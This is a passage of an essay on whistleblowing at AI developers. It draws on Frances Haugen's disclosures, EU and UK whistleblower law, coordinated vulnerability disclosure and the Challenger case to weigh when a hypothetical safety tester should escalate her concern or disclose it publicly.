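Haugen used three channels almost at once. She left her job as a product manager at Facebook in May 2021 with copies of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion. She gave them to Jeff Horwitz at the *Wall Street Journal*, her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, and Congress received redacted copies.

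The *Journal* began publishing on 13 September. Its best-known article revealed that Facebook's own researchers had found Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. On 27 September the company paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. Haugen hadn't yet made her name public, so her testimony can't have caused the pause. The articles were probably a major cause, but not the only one. In May, forty-four attorneys general had asked the company to drop the plan, and its head of safety was due to face a Senate hearing three days after the announcement.

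Haugen testified to the Senate on 5 October, to a committee of the British Parliament later that month, and to the European Parliament in November. The EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act were both under way before she was publicly known. The European Commission had proposed its law in December 2020, and the British government had published a draft in May 2021. AIWI states that her testimony "directly shaped" both laws, but the dates support a weaker claim. She didn't put the subject on legislators' agenda, though she could give them evidence for stricter clauses and make the bills harder to weaken.

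She achieved less in Washington, where no comparable bill was close to passing. The senators who led her hearing introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House didn't vote on it before that Congress ended. Her testimony seems to have had more effect where legislators already had a draft law to amend.

The SEC complaints alleged that Facebook had misled investors about the harms it knew of. They are not publicly known to have led to any enforcement action, but they may still have been worth filing for the legal protection.

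State officials, who were not her main audience, produced the largest result. In November 2021 a group of attorneys general announced an investigation of Meta, Facebook's parent company, over Instagram's effects on young people, citing recent reports about the company's research. Dozens of states sued in 2023, and Meta settled in August 2026.

Timing separates some of these effects, since the product was paused before the testimony and the two European bills came before both the articles and the testimony. The rest can't be separated. Senators learned what to ask from the newspaper, television networks covered the hearing because a named witness was there, and the attorneys general relied on documents that the press had made famous. Without the articles, the states might never have known what to look for, though the articles could not have forced Meta to settle.

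Haugen's disclosures also show how little can change in the tester's eight weeks. Eight weeks after the first article, she had testified in Washington, London and Brussels, but the clearest change at Facebook was still its decision in the second week to pause a product. The attorneys general had not yet announced their investigation, and the settlement was almost five years away.

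## Graduated escalation: order, deadlines and exceptions

Frances Haugen used her three channels at almost the same time, but most laws and ethical guidelines favour graduated escalation, starting with the least public recipient that could fix the problem. The tester has already begun this way with her two internal complaints, as many whistleblowers do. In *Whistleblowing as a protracted process*, Vandekerckhove and Phillips found that British workers who raised concerns tended to look for a more independent recipient with each attempt, and usually tried two or three times inside the organisation before going outside it. This finding doesn't show that they were right to escalate in that order.

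### Why the quieter channels come first

A confidential report does less damage than a public one if it turns out to be unnecessary. Suppose the company cancelled the tester's runs because it had hired an outside laboratory to do them, and nobody told her. An official at the EU AI Office could find that out with one question and close the case. If a newspaper had already reported the cancellation, the company might have lost customers over a test that was going ahead anyway. Even if the tester is right, a quiet warning lets managers correct the problem without backing down in public.

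A tester who reports confidentially can also go to a journalist later, but she can't take back a published article. The judges in *Guja* accordingly treated publicity as a last resort, for cases where confidential reporting is clearly impracticable.

These reasons are strongest when waiting does little harm. In Beri and Baker's sample of 30 cases, 80% involved continuing wrongdoing rather than a single event. Where they could tell when the wrongdoing ended, it had typically lasted about three years. Waiting three months for a regulator is a modest delay compared with that, but it is longer than the eight weeks the tester has.

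### The EU directive's steps and time limits

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), makes legal protection depend partly on the order of reporting steps. It requires member states to encourage internal reporting first if the employer can deal with the breach effectively and the employee sees no risk of retaliation, but employees may go straight to an authority. Employers and authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days. They then have up to three months to give feedback, though authorities may take up to six in justified cases.

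Under Article 15, a person who goes public keeps her protection if any one of these conditions holds:

- **No action.** She reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action within the time limit.
- **Danger.** She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it risks irreversible damage.
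- **A closed route.** She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation, or that there is a low prospect of anyone effectively addressing the breach because of the particular circumstances of the case. The directive's examples include evidence that somebody may hide or destroy, and an authority that is colluding with the wrongdoer.

Waiting out the time limit wouldn't help the tester, because even a three-month limit would expire after the launch. Her two internal complaints don't start that period. The guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu suggests that an unanswered internal report can be enough, but Article 15 requires a report to an authority as well. The authority might also respond appropriately without giving her what she wants, for instance by assessing the breach and finding it clearly minor.

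She would do better to rely on the danger condition, because she needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the breach *may* be an imminent danger. It also helps her that an outbreak can't be undone. The company would reply that an unfinished test is a gap in its knowledge, not a danger. No court seems to have decided how the condition applies to an AI model.

The wording about low prospects applies only when the problem comes from the circumstances of the particular case. A general belief that regulators are slow or short of staff probably wouldn't qualify. A reply from officials that they couldn't act on an unreleased model would be much better evidence.

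The directive also protects her from liability for breaking confidentiality only if she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. The published promise and the message cancelling the runs easily meet that standard, but the test logs probably don't. If the company punishes her for a protected disclosure, it must prove that it had a different and justified reason, and it can't use her employment contract to waive these rights.

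### How the directive covers breaches of the AI Act

Article 87 of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) applies the directive, which is five years older, to reports of infringements of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. Pingen explains that until then, people who reported such infringements had to rely mainly on the AI Office to keep their identities confidential.

An insider in the EU can now report to the AI Office or to a national authority. The directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same conditions as those who report to national ones. The guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu, written before August 2026, predicted that national authorities would offer the strongest protection, since they could refer the case to Brussels. But a referral could take weeks the tester doesn't have, because the directive requires it only "within a reasonable time".

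If she used the office's general complaints form by mistake, she could lose time as well as her anonymity. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the form excludes breaches of the duties on providers of general-purpose models, which are the duties her company would be breaking.

The protection covers breaches of the law, not dangers in general. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it is unclear whether the protection covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. However, the directive's definition of "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. An employee could therefore report a company for running a biological test designed to find nothing, even if the test met the wording of the company's duty to evaluate the model.

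### Britain's rising conditions

The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* sets stricter conditions as a worker moves from telling her employer to telling an official body and then anyone else, but it sets no timetable for these steps.

| Recipient | Main conditions for protection |
|---|---|
| Employer | The worker reasonably believes that the information tends to show a listed failure, such as a breach of the law or a danger to health or safety, and that disclosing it is in the public interest |
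| Prescribed person | She also reasonably believes that the failure falls within that body's remit and that what she alleges is substantially true |
| Anyone else, including a journalist | She reasonably believes that what she alleges is substantially true, doesn't act for personal gain, meets one of three further conditions, and acts reasonably in all the circumstances |
| Anyone else, if the failure is exceptionally serious | As for a journalist, but without the three further conditions |

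She meets one of the further conditions if she has already given substantially the same information to her employer or a prescribed person, or if she reasonably believes that her employer will retaliate if she reports to either of them. If no prescribed person covers the failure, she can also meet one by reasonably believing that her employer is likely to hide or destroy the evidence.

A tester in London could therefore rely on her complaints to her manager and the head of safety, which wouldn't be enough in Berlin, and she wouldn't have to wait three months. An employment tribunal would still have to find that she acted reasonably. It would consider whom she told, how serious the failure was, whether it was likely to continue, what the company had done about her complaints, and whether she had followed the company's procedure. Giving two documents to an established newspaper would be much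 easier to defend than posting the logs online.

She might also argue that the failure was exceptionally serious. But the tribunal would judge the seriousness for itself, so her sincere belief that the model was dangerous wouldn't be enough.

The 1998 act originally required good faith as well. Parliament removed that condition in 2013, and *Employment Rights Act 1996, Section 43G* (1996) now omits it. A worker who acted in bad faith keeps her protection, though a tribunal can still reduce her compensation. The change makes sense because people's motives are mixed, and a true warning is just as useful to the public whatever the motive. At least a third of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample seem to have acted partly from a grudge.

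The tester can go to the press sooner under British law than under German law, but she may not learn whether British law protected her until a tribunal decides, long after the launch. German law gives her more certainty because she can look up the date on which an authority's deadline expires.

### Fixed deadlines for software flaws

Neither law tells an insider how long to give a recipient if three months is too long. Computer security researchers have faced a similar question for decades, and many use a practice called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the company that makes the program and sets a deadline for publishing the details. The company uses the time to write a fix, or patch. The researcher publishes once users can install the patch, or at the deadline if the company hasn't produced one. The CERT Coordination Center, an American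 clearing house for these reports, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero team allows 90, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

A fixed date prevents the company from endlessly asking for a little more time. It also spares the researcher from deciding under pressure when the company has had long enough. Insiders could benefit from a fixed date too. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers in which half reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia. The tester should choose her date before she sends her report, while she can still think calmly.

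Publishing flaws seems to speed up repairs. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, compared how quickly companies patched flaws before and after the details became public. They found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If that chance stayed constant over time, an average wait of 50 days would fall to about 20.

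*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, reanalyses the researchers' data. It shows that, before adjusting for severity, public flaws stayed unrepaired for longer than private ones. The post's explanation is that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and companies repair those first. After adjusting for severity, the blogger estimated that private flaws took 35% longer to repair. But he based this on a positive coefficient, which in that type of model would normally indicate a faster repair, so his estimate adds little support for the view that disclosure speeds up repairs.

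Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed similar practices for AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They wanted a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, and disclosure programmes in which developers promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. They also proposed a coordination centre that would send each report to every developer it might concern. A trick that gets round one model's safeguards often works on others, so a researcher who told only one company could leave the rest exposed.

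These proposals are mainly for outsiders who test a finished system, and would help somebody who discovered that a released model gave dangerous biological advice. The tester's complaint, however, is that her own company stopped looking for that kind of problem.

### Why a dangerous decision is different from a software flaw

Software flaws are usually unintentional, and engineers need time to work out a repair. The tester's managers deliberately cancelled the runs, and they already know how to reverse that decision. A long private deadline would give them time to change their minds, but also to prepare a defence or rewrite the promise.

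It is also harder to tell whether a bad decision has been corrected than whether a software flaw has been fixed. Anyone with the right skills can install a patch and check whether the attack still works. But if the company offered extra monitoring in place of the missing runs, experts could disagree about whether that was enough, and the tester would have to decide whether to escalate to the next recipient.

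Security researchers wait because early publication would help attackers harm the program's users. An article about the cancelled test would help attackers much less, provided the journalist left out the logs, and most of the harm would fall on the company and its staff. That harm matters, but it doesn't justify as long a delay.

An employee also can't safely announce her deadline to the company as an outside researcher can. Doing so would identify her, and the company could then dismiss her or ask a court to stop publication. A threat to expose the company could look like blackmail, especially if she asked for anything for herself. She would do better to discuss her deadline with a lawyer and give officials the launch date but not the deadline.

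A change Project Zero made in 2025 may suit the tester better. About a week after reporting a flaw, the team began announcing which product contained it and when the deadline would expire, but not the technical details. The tester could similarly disclose that the biological test is unfinished and when the model goes on sale, without revealing the results from the completed half.

### A worked example

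How long to wait depends on what each recipient might achieve and what could go wrong in the meantime. Suppose a report to a regulator has a 15% chance of averting the harm, but takes three months to work. An article has a 40% chance and works at once. Assume also that the two channels succeed or fail independently. An insider who tries the regulator first, and the press only if the regulator fails, has an overall chance of

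0.15 + 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.49.

That is better than the 40% she would get from the press alone, but only if the harm is still preventable after three months. Let *r* be the chance that it becomes irreversible in any one month. The chance that it is still preventable after three months is (1 − *r*)³, so going to the regulator first now gives her a 0.49 × (1 − *r*)³ chance of success. This falls below 0.40 when

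*r* > 1 − (0.40 ÷ 0.49)^(1/3) ≈ 0.065.

She should therefore prefer the press alone to waiting if the monthly risk is above about 6.5%.

She could also use both channels at once. If waiting is harmless, her chance is again 0.49, because she fails only if both channels fail (1 − 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.49). If waiting is risky, using both at once beats either alternative, because the delay affects only the 9 points that the regulator adds to the article's 40%.

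| Monthly risk that the harm becomes irreversible | Regulator, then press | Press alone | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49% | 40% | 49% |
| 2% | 46% | 40% | 48% |
| 5% | 42% | 40% | 48% |
| 10% | 36% | 40% | 47% |

Waiting would not improve her chance of averting the harm, but it could spare other people the damage that publicity causes. Using both channels at once always causes that damage, whereas trying the regulator first avoids it in the 15% of cases where the regulator succeeds.

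Suppose averting the harm is worth 100 points and publicity does 20 points of damage to other people. If waiting is harmless, an insider should try the regulator first. That scores 49 − 0.85 × 20 = 32, since she would go to the press only 85% of the time, while going to both at once scores 49 − 20 = 29. If she would drop the story once the harm had become irreversible, going to both at once is better when the risk of that happening exceeds about 4.6% a month. If publicity did only 10 points of damage, that threshold would fall to about 1.6%. An insider who can keep an article narrow and harmless therefore has less reason to delay it.

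The assumption of independence is doubtful, because weak evidence would hurt her chances with both the regulator and the press. Suppose the press has only a 30% chance of succeeding when the regulator fails. Trying the regulator first then has a 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 0.405 chance of success, and a monthly risk of just 0.4% is enough to make going straight to the press better.

One channel can also help the other. A regulator's failure to act on a warning is newsworthy, and if it raised the press's chance of success to 50%, trying the regulator first would give an overall chance of 0.575. The insider could then accept a monthly risk of up to about 11% before the press alone was better. An article can also push officials to act. If it raised the regulator's chance from 15% to 25%, using both at once would give an overall chance of 1 − 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.55.

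No insider can measure these probabilities precisely, but she may be able to tell roughly how fast the danger is growing. In the tester's case, the risk rises sharply on launch day. If nobody could undo the harm after that, waiting three months would leave her no chance of preventing it, however capable the regulator.

### When to skip a step

**The harm is imminent.** An insider shouldn't wait for a recipient who can't respond before the harm becomes irreversible. The AI Office could take almost three of the tester's eight weeks just to decide whether it can handle her report. If a journalist then needed six weeks to check and publish the story, it would appear about a week after the launch.

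She can avoid this by overlapping the steps. She could report to the AI Office on the first day, with the launch date at the top, and contact the journalist the same week. If officials acted quickly, she could ask him to hold the story, though he wouldn't have to agree. In Europe, she would probably have to rely on the directive's provision on danger, since the authority's deadline would not have passed.

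**The recipient lacks the power or the will to act.** If the regulator's chance of success in the example were 2% instead of 15%, trying it first would raise her overall chance only from 40% to about 41%, and a monthly risk of 1% would cancel the gain. She might still send the report to put her concern on record or secure legal protection, but she shouldn't wait for a reply.

Before escalating, a whistleblower needs some evidence that officials won't act, such as a refusal, a missed time limit or a history of closing similar cases. Distrust alone isn't enough, because it is too common. At least 40% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample were discouraged by doubts that anyone would act on their report, yet everyone in the sample eventually had some success. So such doubts can be wrong, though a sample of successes can't show how often. The AI Office's preference for talking to companies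 first doesn't prove that it is unwilling to act, since it has already sent formal demands for documents.

Going to the regulator first may be a mistake if the company is likely to conceal the evidence. Officials' questions may alert managers, who could then delete messages or warn staff not to talk, leaving less evidence for a later article. In the example, if this cut the press's chance of success from 40% to below about 29%, going to the regulator first would be worse than using the press alone, even if the harm were not imminent.

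Lawful copies of the tester's two documents would reduce this risk. If the company is likely to conceal evidence, that is also a better reason not to warn it than to avoid an authority. PPC Land reports that amendments to the AI Act in July 2026 gave the AI Office inspection and sealing powers, which no journalist has. British law makes a similar distinction, since it counts likely concealment only if no prescribed person covers the failure.

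Under both laws, fear of retaliation is also a ground for escalating. That fear is a good reason to avoid a recipient who would expose the insider, but a weaker reason to choose the press, because an article often makes her easier to identify.

### Does the lack of a licensing authority make every case an exception?

These exceptions could make graduated escalation meaningless in the AI industry, where people are now recommending it. If no authority licenses releases, an insider could always say that officials lack the power to stop one, and then go straight to a newspaper.

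This objection is partly right, because a company can start selling an AI model while officials are still deciding whether they have jurisdiction. Insiders will therefore be justified in skipping a step more often in AI cases, and if they follow time limits borrowed from licensed industries, they could still be waiting when the harm occurs.

Officials who can't license a model may have other useful powers. For example, the AI Office can demand records, and the Federal Trade Commission can go to court over a false promise. The tester should ask whether a recipient can do what she needs in the time left, even if it lacks some of a medicines regulator's powers.

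Having a reason to skip one recipient also doesn't justify skipping all the less public ones. If California's Office of Emergency Services can't act on a cancelled test, the state's Attorney General may be able to. If neither can, a private call to a senator's aide is still a less public option than an article.

Some dangers may have no suitable official recipient. An American company could use a risky model only internally without breaking any law or published promise. An employee who took that concern to a legislator or a journalist wouldn't be skipping an effective official channel, because none would exist. Under the fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter, employees should similarly try an adequate anonymous process first, but only once one exists.

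If a capable authority exists, the missing licence mainly affects how long an insider should wait for it to act. Three months might be reasonable for a danger a year away. Even three weeks would be too long for the tester to wait before calling the journalist.

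## Whether disclosure that cannot change the outcome is justified

An insider can choose her recipients well and still expect her disclosure to change nothing. Under De George's fifth condition, she then has no duty to speak, though she still may. She needs some reason to do so, since a disclosure can end her career and hurt innocent people.

### Three ways for a disclosure to be futile

The tester might expect disclosure to change nothing because nobody she could tell has the power to act. Suppose her company has publicly withdrawn its promise to finish the biological test. Officials no longer have a false statement to pursue, and no law where she works requires the test.

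Someone deciding whether to disclose a risk may think it is too late to change the outcome. For example, the company may have already published the model's weights, so anyone can run the model at home and the release can't be reversed.

She may also think that a rival will cause the harm anyway. If another developer is about to release an equally capable model that is also untested, stopping her company's launch would leave the public facing the same danger.

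Each belief can be wrong. Officials who have no power this year may gain it next year, as the EU AI Office did in August 2026. Nobody can recall published weights, but hospitals can still prepare for their misuse. The belief about the rival is a forecast of other people's decisions, which press coverage of the disclosure may change. Her managers also have a reason to encourage that belief, because it excuses almost anything they might do.

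An argument that answers one of these beliefs may not answer another. If her company is behaving badly, it is doing so whatever its rivals do. This is a good reply to the belief about the rival, but it doesn't give any official the power to act. A warning can help people prepare for a harm that nobody has the power to stop, but only if it comes before the harm happens.

### Avoiding complicity

In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), Michael Davis argued that the standard theory, which is essentially De George's, conflicts with what people know about actual whistleblowers. *On complicity theory* (Kline, 2006) lists the three conflicts as the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure. The standard theory starts from a modest duty to prevent harm when doing so requires little sacrifice, but whistleblowers often sacrifice a great deal. Many reveal wrongs that injure nobody in the usual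 sense. And they seldom prevent much harm, often because they speak after it has happened.

Davis's claim that whistleblowers "seldom" prevent harm is hard to check because nobody has good figures on how often they fail. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact rate. If even a few people who prevented nothing were clearly right to speak, something other than prevention must have justified their doing so.

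He proposed that the justification is avoiding complicity. Under his theory, an employee must reveal what she knows to the public, or to somebody who suitably represents it, when:

1. her information comes from her work for an organisation;
2. she belongs to the organisation voluntarily;
3. she believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is doing something seriously wrong;
4. she believes that her work will contribute to the wrong if she stays silent;
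5. she has good grounds for both beliefs; and
6. both beliefs are true.

None of the conditions requires disclosure to prevent anything. Jing explains in *Speaking Truth to Power?* that, on this view, complicity is wrong regardless of its consequences.

The tester ran half of the biological test. If her company cites that work to reassure customers, her results will make the launch look safer than anybody knows it to be. Davis's theory would then give her a duty to speak even if the launch goes ahead and a rival's model is just as dangerous, because neither fact changes her own contribution. The theory gives her less reason to speak once the wrong is completely over, because her silence no longer contributes to it unless the company is still covering it up.

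One objection is that she could resign and stop contributing without revealing anything. The reply is that the company could go on citing her finished work, but this supports less than Davis wanted. If the company agreed to her request to state that the test is incomplete, her work would no longer mislead anyone. Her complicity in the deception would end, although the launch would be as dangerous as before.

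The theory also covers too few people. Beri and Baker judged that only 20% to 33% of the whistleblowers in their sample were complicit in the wrongdoing they reported. They may have used a narrower idea of complicity than Davis, who counts any work that contributes to the wrongdoing. Still, a payroll clerk who saw the cancellation message by accident would have no duty to disclose it under his theory, although the clerk could inform the public as well as the tester.

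Kline thinks the three paradoxes rest on misreadings of the standard theory or of famous cases. He also argues that Davis can't explain why governments and the public encourage whistleblowers, since a disclosure can hurt a company's reputation and share value and lead to job losses. People presumably accept those losses because they want to stop harm, and they gain little from an employee's clear conscience. This seems right about why whistleblower laws exist. It is less damaging to Davis's account of what an individual owes, since someone can use a law for a different purpose than the one it was written for.

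Jing describes another account of the duty to report that doesn't depend on the insider's guilt. The philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola treat wrongdoing as a failure of the organisation, and whistleblowing as part of how it corrects itself. On this view, the clerk could owe a report simply as a member of staff. Jing objects that the account relies on organisations that already want to be accountable. This objection applies to the tester, whose managers have twice declined to correct anything.

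### Protest without hope of effect

In *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, first published in 1979, Hill (2012) considers people who have no reasonable hope of ending an injustice, preventing another or moving anyone's conscience. He defends the idea that they may still have reason to protest, because protest dissociates them from the wrong. A group member who says nothing can seem to go along with what the group does, and she can reasonably care about her stance toward a wrong as well as the effects of her actions.

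This reason applies to the clerk as well as the tester, since it doesn't require either of them to have contributed to the wrong. It also applies whether the disclosure is futile because officials are powerless, the damage is done, or a rival is about to do the same.

The case for disclosure as a protest becomes much weaker when it hurts other people. Boot (2019), in *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing*, reports broad agreement among scholars that unauthorised disclosure is wrong unless something justifies it, because it may break a promise or endanger people. He is writing about classified documents, but the tester has also promised confidentiality. If the message appears in a newspaper, the company will investigate everyone who knew about the cancelled runs. If a colleague lost his job as a result, the tester's wish to take a stand would be a weak justification.

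She can usually dissociate herself without disclosing anything confidential. She can refuse to sign the test report, or resign and say she disagrees with how the company treats safety. Hill's argument therefore supports protest more than disclosure. But if a published safety report has her name on it, the only way to dissociate herself from it may be to say publicly that the test behind it is unfinished.

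### Testimony after the Challenger disaster

Davis tested his theory on a disaster that nobody could undo, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets. On earlier flights, hot gas had burned past the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between each rocket's segments. Six months before the disaster, Boisjoly warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order — loss of human life", according to Michigan Public (2026). On the evening of 27 January 1986, he and other engineers argued against launching in the cold forecast for the next morning. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board.

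A presidential commission led by William Rogers heard Boisjoly in a closed session on 14 February and again on 25 February. The commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* includes a transcript of the first session, in which Rogers asked who had been involved in the decision, what they had said, what documents existed and whether anyone had impounded critical ones. The commission's staff then built a chronology from the testimony and documents and gave it to the witnesses to correct.

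Boisjoly could no longer save the crew. He may have prevented the falsification of an important historical record, but Davis thinks that calling such falsification a "harm" stretches the word until it means little more than "moral wrong". On the complicity theory, Boisjoly had to speak because his silence would have helped his company mislead the commission. A defender of De George could answer more simply that other shuttles were due to fly with the same joint. In June 1986, the commission reported that the joint had failed and that the decision to launch was flawed, and NASA redesigned the joint before the next shuttle flight in 1988.

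His testimony wasn't the only cause of that, since physical evidence also pointed to the joint and other Thiokol engineers testified too. But the case shows several ways a disclosure can be useful after it is too late to prevent the original harm.

Disclosure that cannot change the outcome can still leave a record. The commission could compare what managers remembered with a memo Boisjoly had written six months earlier. He wrote it for his superiors, and it became valuable outside the company only because it existed when somebody came to ask. The tester should write down now what management cancelled and why she objected, with a date, even if she tells nobody outside. Later investigators may not know whom to ask for a private note, so a confidential report to an official body would make the record easier to find. Such records can also last a long time. *Series 1, Roger Boisjoly papers*, in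 the Online Archive of California, lists photographs of O-ring tests and transcripts from a 1988 lawsuit against his employer.

A disclosure that cannot change the outcome can still corroborate other people's accounts. The Rogers Commission heard Boisjoly and two fellow Thiokol engineers, Arnold Thompson and Allan McDonald, on the same day, 25 February. Managers would have found it easier to dismiss one man with a grievance. A failed disclosure can also support a later insider's account. In at least 67% of Beri and Baker's cases, somebody had already blown the whistle on the same organisation, and in at least 53% somebody did so again afterwards. However, most of these organisations were very large, and a developer with a few thousand staff will produce fewer whistleblowers.

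Colleagues may also have reasons to keep quiet. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models mathematically how British hospital staff decide whether to support someone who has spoken up. No colleague supports her once shared involvement in the wrongdoing passes a certain level, which is lower where managers have more control over careers. Protecting the whistleblower's job doesn't change this, because her colleagues fear for themselves. The model is theoretical rather than based on observations of real hospitals, and the result applies only to wrongdoing that isn't severe enough for outsiders to verify. But it fits an AI developer where many engineers have approved shortened tests. A tester who speaks up can't count on those engineers, so a document that outsiders can check is more useful to her than a promise of support.

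**Evidence for a future law.** Legislators could still cite the cancelled test a year after the model went on sale.

Apart from any democratic claim people have to be informed, disclosure may give them time to protect themselves from a danger they can't stop. If they know that a company's model hasn't been fully checked, health officials can watch more closely for unusual outbreaks, and companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers more strictly. These precautions help whichever company's model an attacker uses.

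All four are partly claims about delayed effects. A record has practical value only if somebody may read it, and corroboration only if another insider may come forward. A disclosure that can't stop a launch may therefore still achieve something. To justify one that will achieve nothing, an insider would have to rely on Davis or Hill instead.

### A small chance of a large benefit

People who call a disclosure futile often mean only that it will almost certainly fail. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting 10,000 deaths. Its expected value, which is the size of the benefit multiplied by its probability, is

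10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10 lives.

The tester's rough guesses also came to one in a thousand. Few people would call an action futile if it saved ten lives.

This argument works best when officials have little power but still some. The argument fails when it is too late to act, because the chance of averting the deaths is then zero. The benefit is smaller, but not zero, if a rival's model might cause the same deaths anyway. If the chance of that is 90%, stopping the tester's model saves one expected life instead of ten.

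The estimates are unreliable because nobody has tracked thousands of disclosures like hers and counted how many worked. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected value falls from ten lives to a tenth of a life, and she cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth.

A second worry is that the arithmetic would justify almost anything. A one in a million chance of saving all 8 billion people alive is worth 8,000 lives. An insider could use that number to defend publishing her company's trade secrets or her colleagues' private messages, as long as she could imagine a remote connection to a catastrophe.

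Counting remote harms in the same way removes much of this problem. Suppose that publishing the test logs has a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting an outbreak that would kill 10,000 people, and a 1 in 500 chance of helping somebody cause one just as bad. On average, she would save 10 lives and cause 20 deaths. Giving a journalist only the promise and the cancellation message might have the same chance of helping and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, for an average net gain of 9 lives. These figures are invented too, but the comparison doesn't depend on their being exact, because the logs would make the disclosure more dangerous and hardly any more persuasive.

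She should also be able to explain how disclosure could change the outcome. For example, a hospital group might read the article and refuse to buy the model until the company finishes the test, which would give the company a financial reason to finish it. If she can't think of any way disclosure could help, the probability she gives it is only a guess that makes a terrible outcome seem like a reason to act.

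Even a sound estimate of expected lives saved doesn't easily create a duty to disclose. Bouville (2007), in *Whistle-blowing and morality*, replies to those who think insiders must ruin themselves to save lives that they could more simply sell everything they own and send the money to starving people. He thinks this would save more lives than any whistleblower has, yet nobody does it. Some philosophers, including Peter Singer, think people should give away far more than they do. But someone who rejects that duty can't use expected lives saved to impose a similar one on the tester.

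### The case for staying silent

An insider who keeps quiet about a danger she can't prevent may be making a better decision than one who speaks, because her influence inside the company could do more good than the disclosure. Suppose a tester who keeps her job has a 1 in 10 chance of getting an unfinished biological test completed for the next model, which will probably be more capable. If disclosing would cost her the job and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping with the current model, staying silent is a hundred times as likely to get a result.

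Boisjoly lost influence of this kind. He writes in *Post-Disaster Treatment* that he had about two hours alone to prepare for the closed hearing, while the company's publications department made professional slides for management. Afterwards he nominally coordinated the redesign of the seals, but he writes that a senior executive had secretly ordered staff to keep him away from NASA. Thiokol told Congress it was proud of the engineers who had testified. If Boisjoly is right, his testimony helped the commission but left one of the people who best understood the seals with little part in fixing them.

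Luban's *Complicity and Lesser Evils* examines the same problem for government lawyers. Staying may make them complicit in bad policies and get them used to wrongdoing, but it may also be their only chance to soften those policies. Clark's *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (2022) applies Luban's ideas to the first Trump administration, when more than a hundred federal officials resigned on principle and others resisted from inside. One of those ideas is "operational maneuvering room", roughly the freedom a job leaves to do some good.

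The harm to whistleblowers goes beyond losing a job. Bouville cites Rothschild and Miethe's finding that 84% of the whistleblowers they interviewed suffered severe depression or anxiety, and that more than two thirds reported declining physical health. He concludes that blowing the whistle without result was the wrong decision, or perhaps "the right decision that nobody would want to make". This is hard to use as a rule for deciding, because an insider doesn't know the result beforehand. But it is a fair warning to people who would praise her sacrifice while facing no risk themselves.

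Disclosure can also harm people other than the tester. After a leak, managers may share test results with fewer staff, which would make the next cancelled test harder to notice. If newspapers report the tester's unfinished test and the model causes no trouble, editors may be slower to believe another insider whose finished test found a serious danger.

These are serious reasons, and the argument about influence is probably the best. It is also easy to abuse, because an employee can always say that she will do more good next year. The two lawyers in Luban's study both stayed in their posts under the Nazis. Bernhard Lösener helped to draft the Nuremberg Laws and later said that he had tried to limit them. Helmuth James von Moltke used his position to save lives, and the regime executed him. Their cases show that "I stayed to help" can describe very different conduct, though nothing at an AI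 company resembles their circumstances. The tester, who has so far asked twice and changed nothing, could guard against fooling herself by writing down what she expects to change by staying, and by when.

The belief that disclosure is futile can also be self-fulfilling. If each of the dozen people who know about the cancelled runs decides that their own disclosure won't matter, nobody outside will hear from any of them.

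### What she may do and what she must do

Some disclosures that cannot change the outcome are unjustified. The tester shouldn't publish the logs if she expects no benefit, because they could help somebody make a weapon. Nor should she give even the two documents to a newspaper if she thinks nobody will ever use them. The investigation that followed would hurt her colleagues, and Hill's reason for protesting doesn't outweigh that harm when she could resign and criticise the company in general terms.

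But very few disclosures are that hopeless. If the two documents could plausibly help a customer, a health agency or a legislator later on, she may disclose them even though the launch will go ahead. She will probably lose her job, but that risk is hers to take. Boot's proposed legal defence for people who leak government secrets is similar. It requires that the leak serve the public interest, come as a last resort and do as little harm as possible, but not that it be likely to succeed. A confidential report to an official body is even easier to justify, because it creates a record and exposes almost nobody else.

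A duty to disclose requires more than a justification for disclosing. In *Obligatory whistleblowing*, Boot argues that wrongdoing creates obligations to remedy it, but that other moral reasons, such as avoiding harm to people, can outweigh them. It is hard to see how an insider could have such an obligation if nothing is left to remedy, or if she would lose her livelihood for a tiny chance of success. The duty is weaker still if a rival is about to release the same kind of model, though that doesn't make her own company's conduct any better.

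Two duties remain even when she can't change the outcome. If the company uses her half-finished results to suggest it completed the test, she should correct that impression by the least damaging means that works, starting with a written objection inside the company. And if investigators ask her about the cancelled runs after an outbreak, she should tell them the truth, as Boisjoly did, because by then her silence would help the company mislead them.
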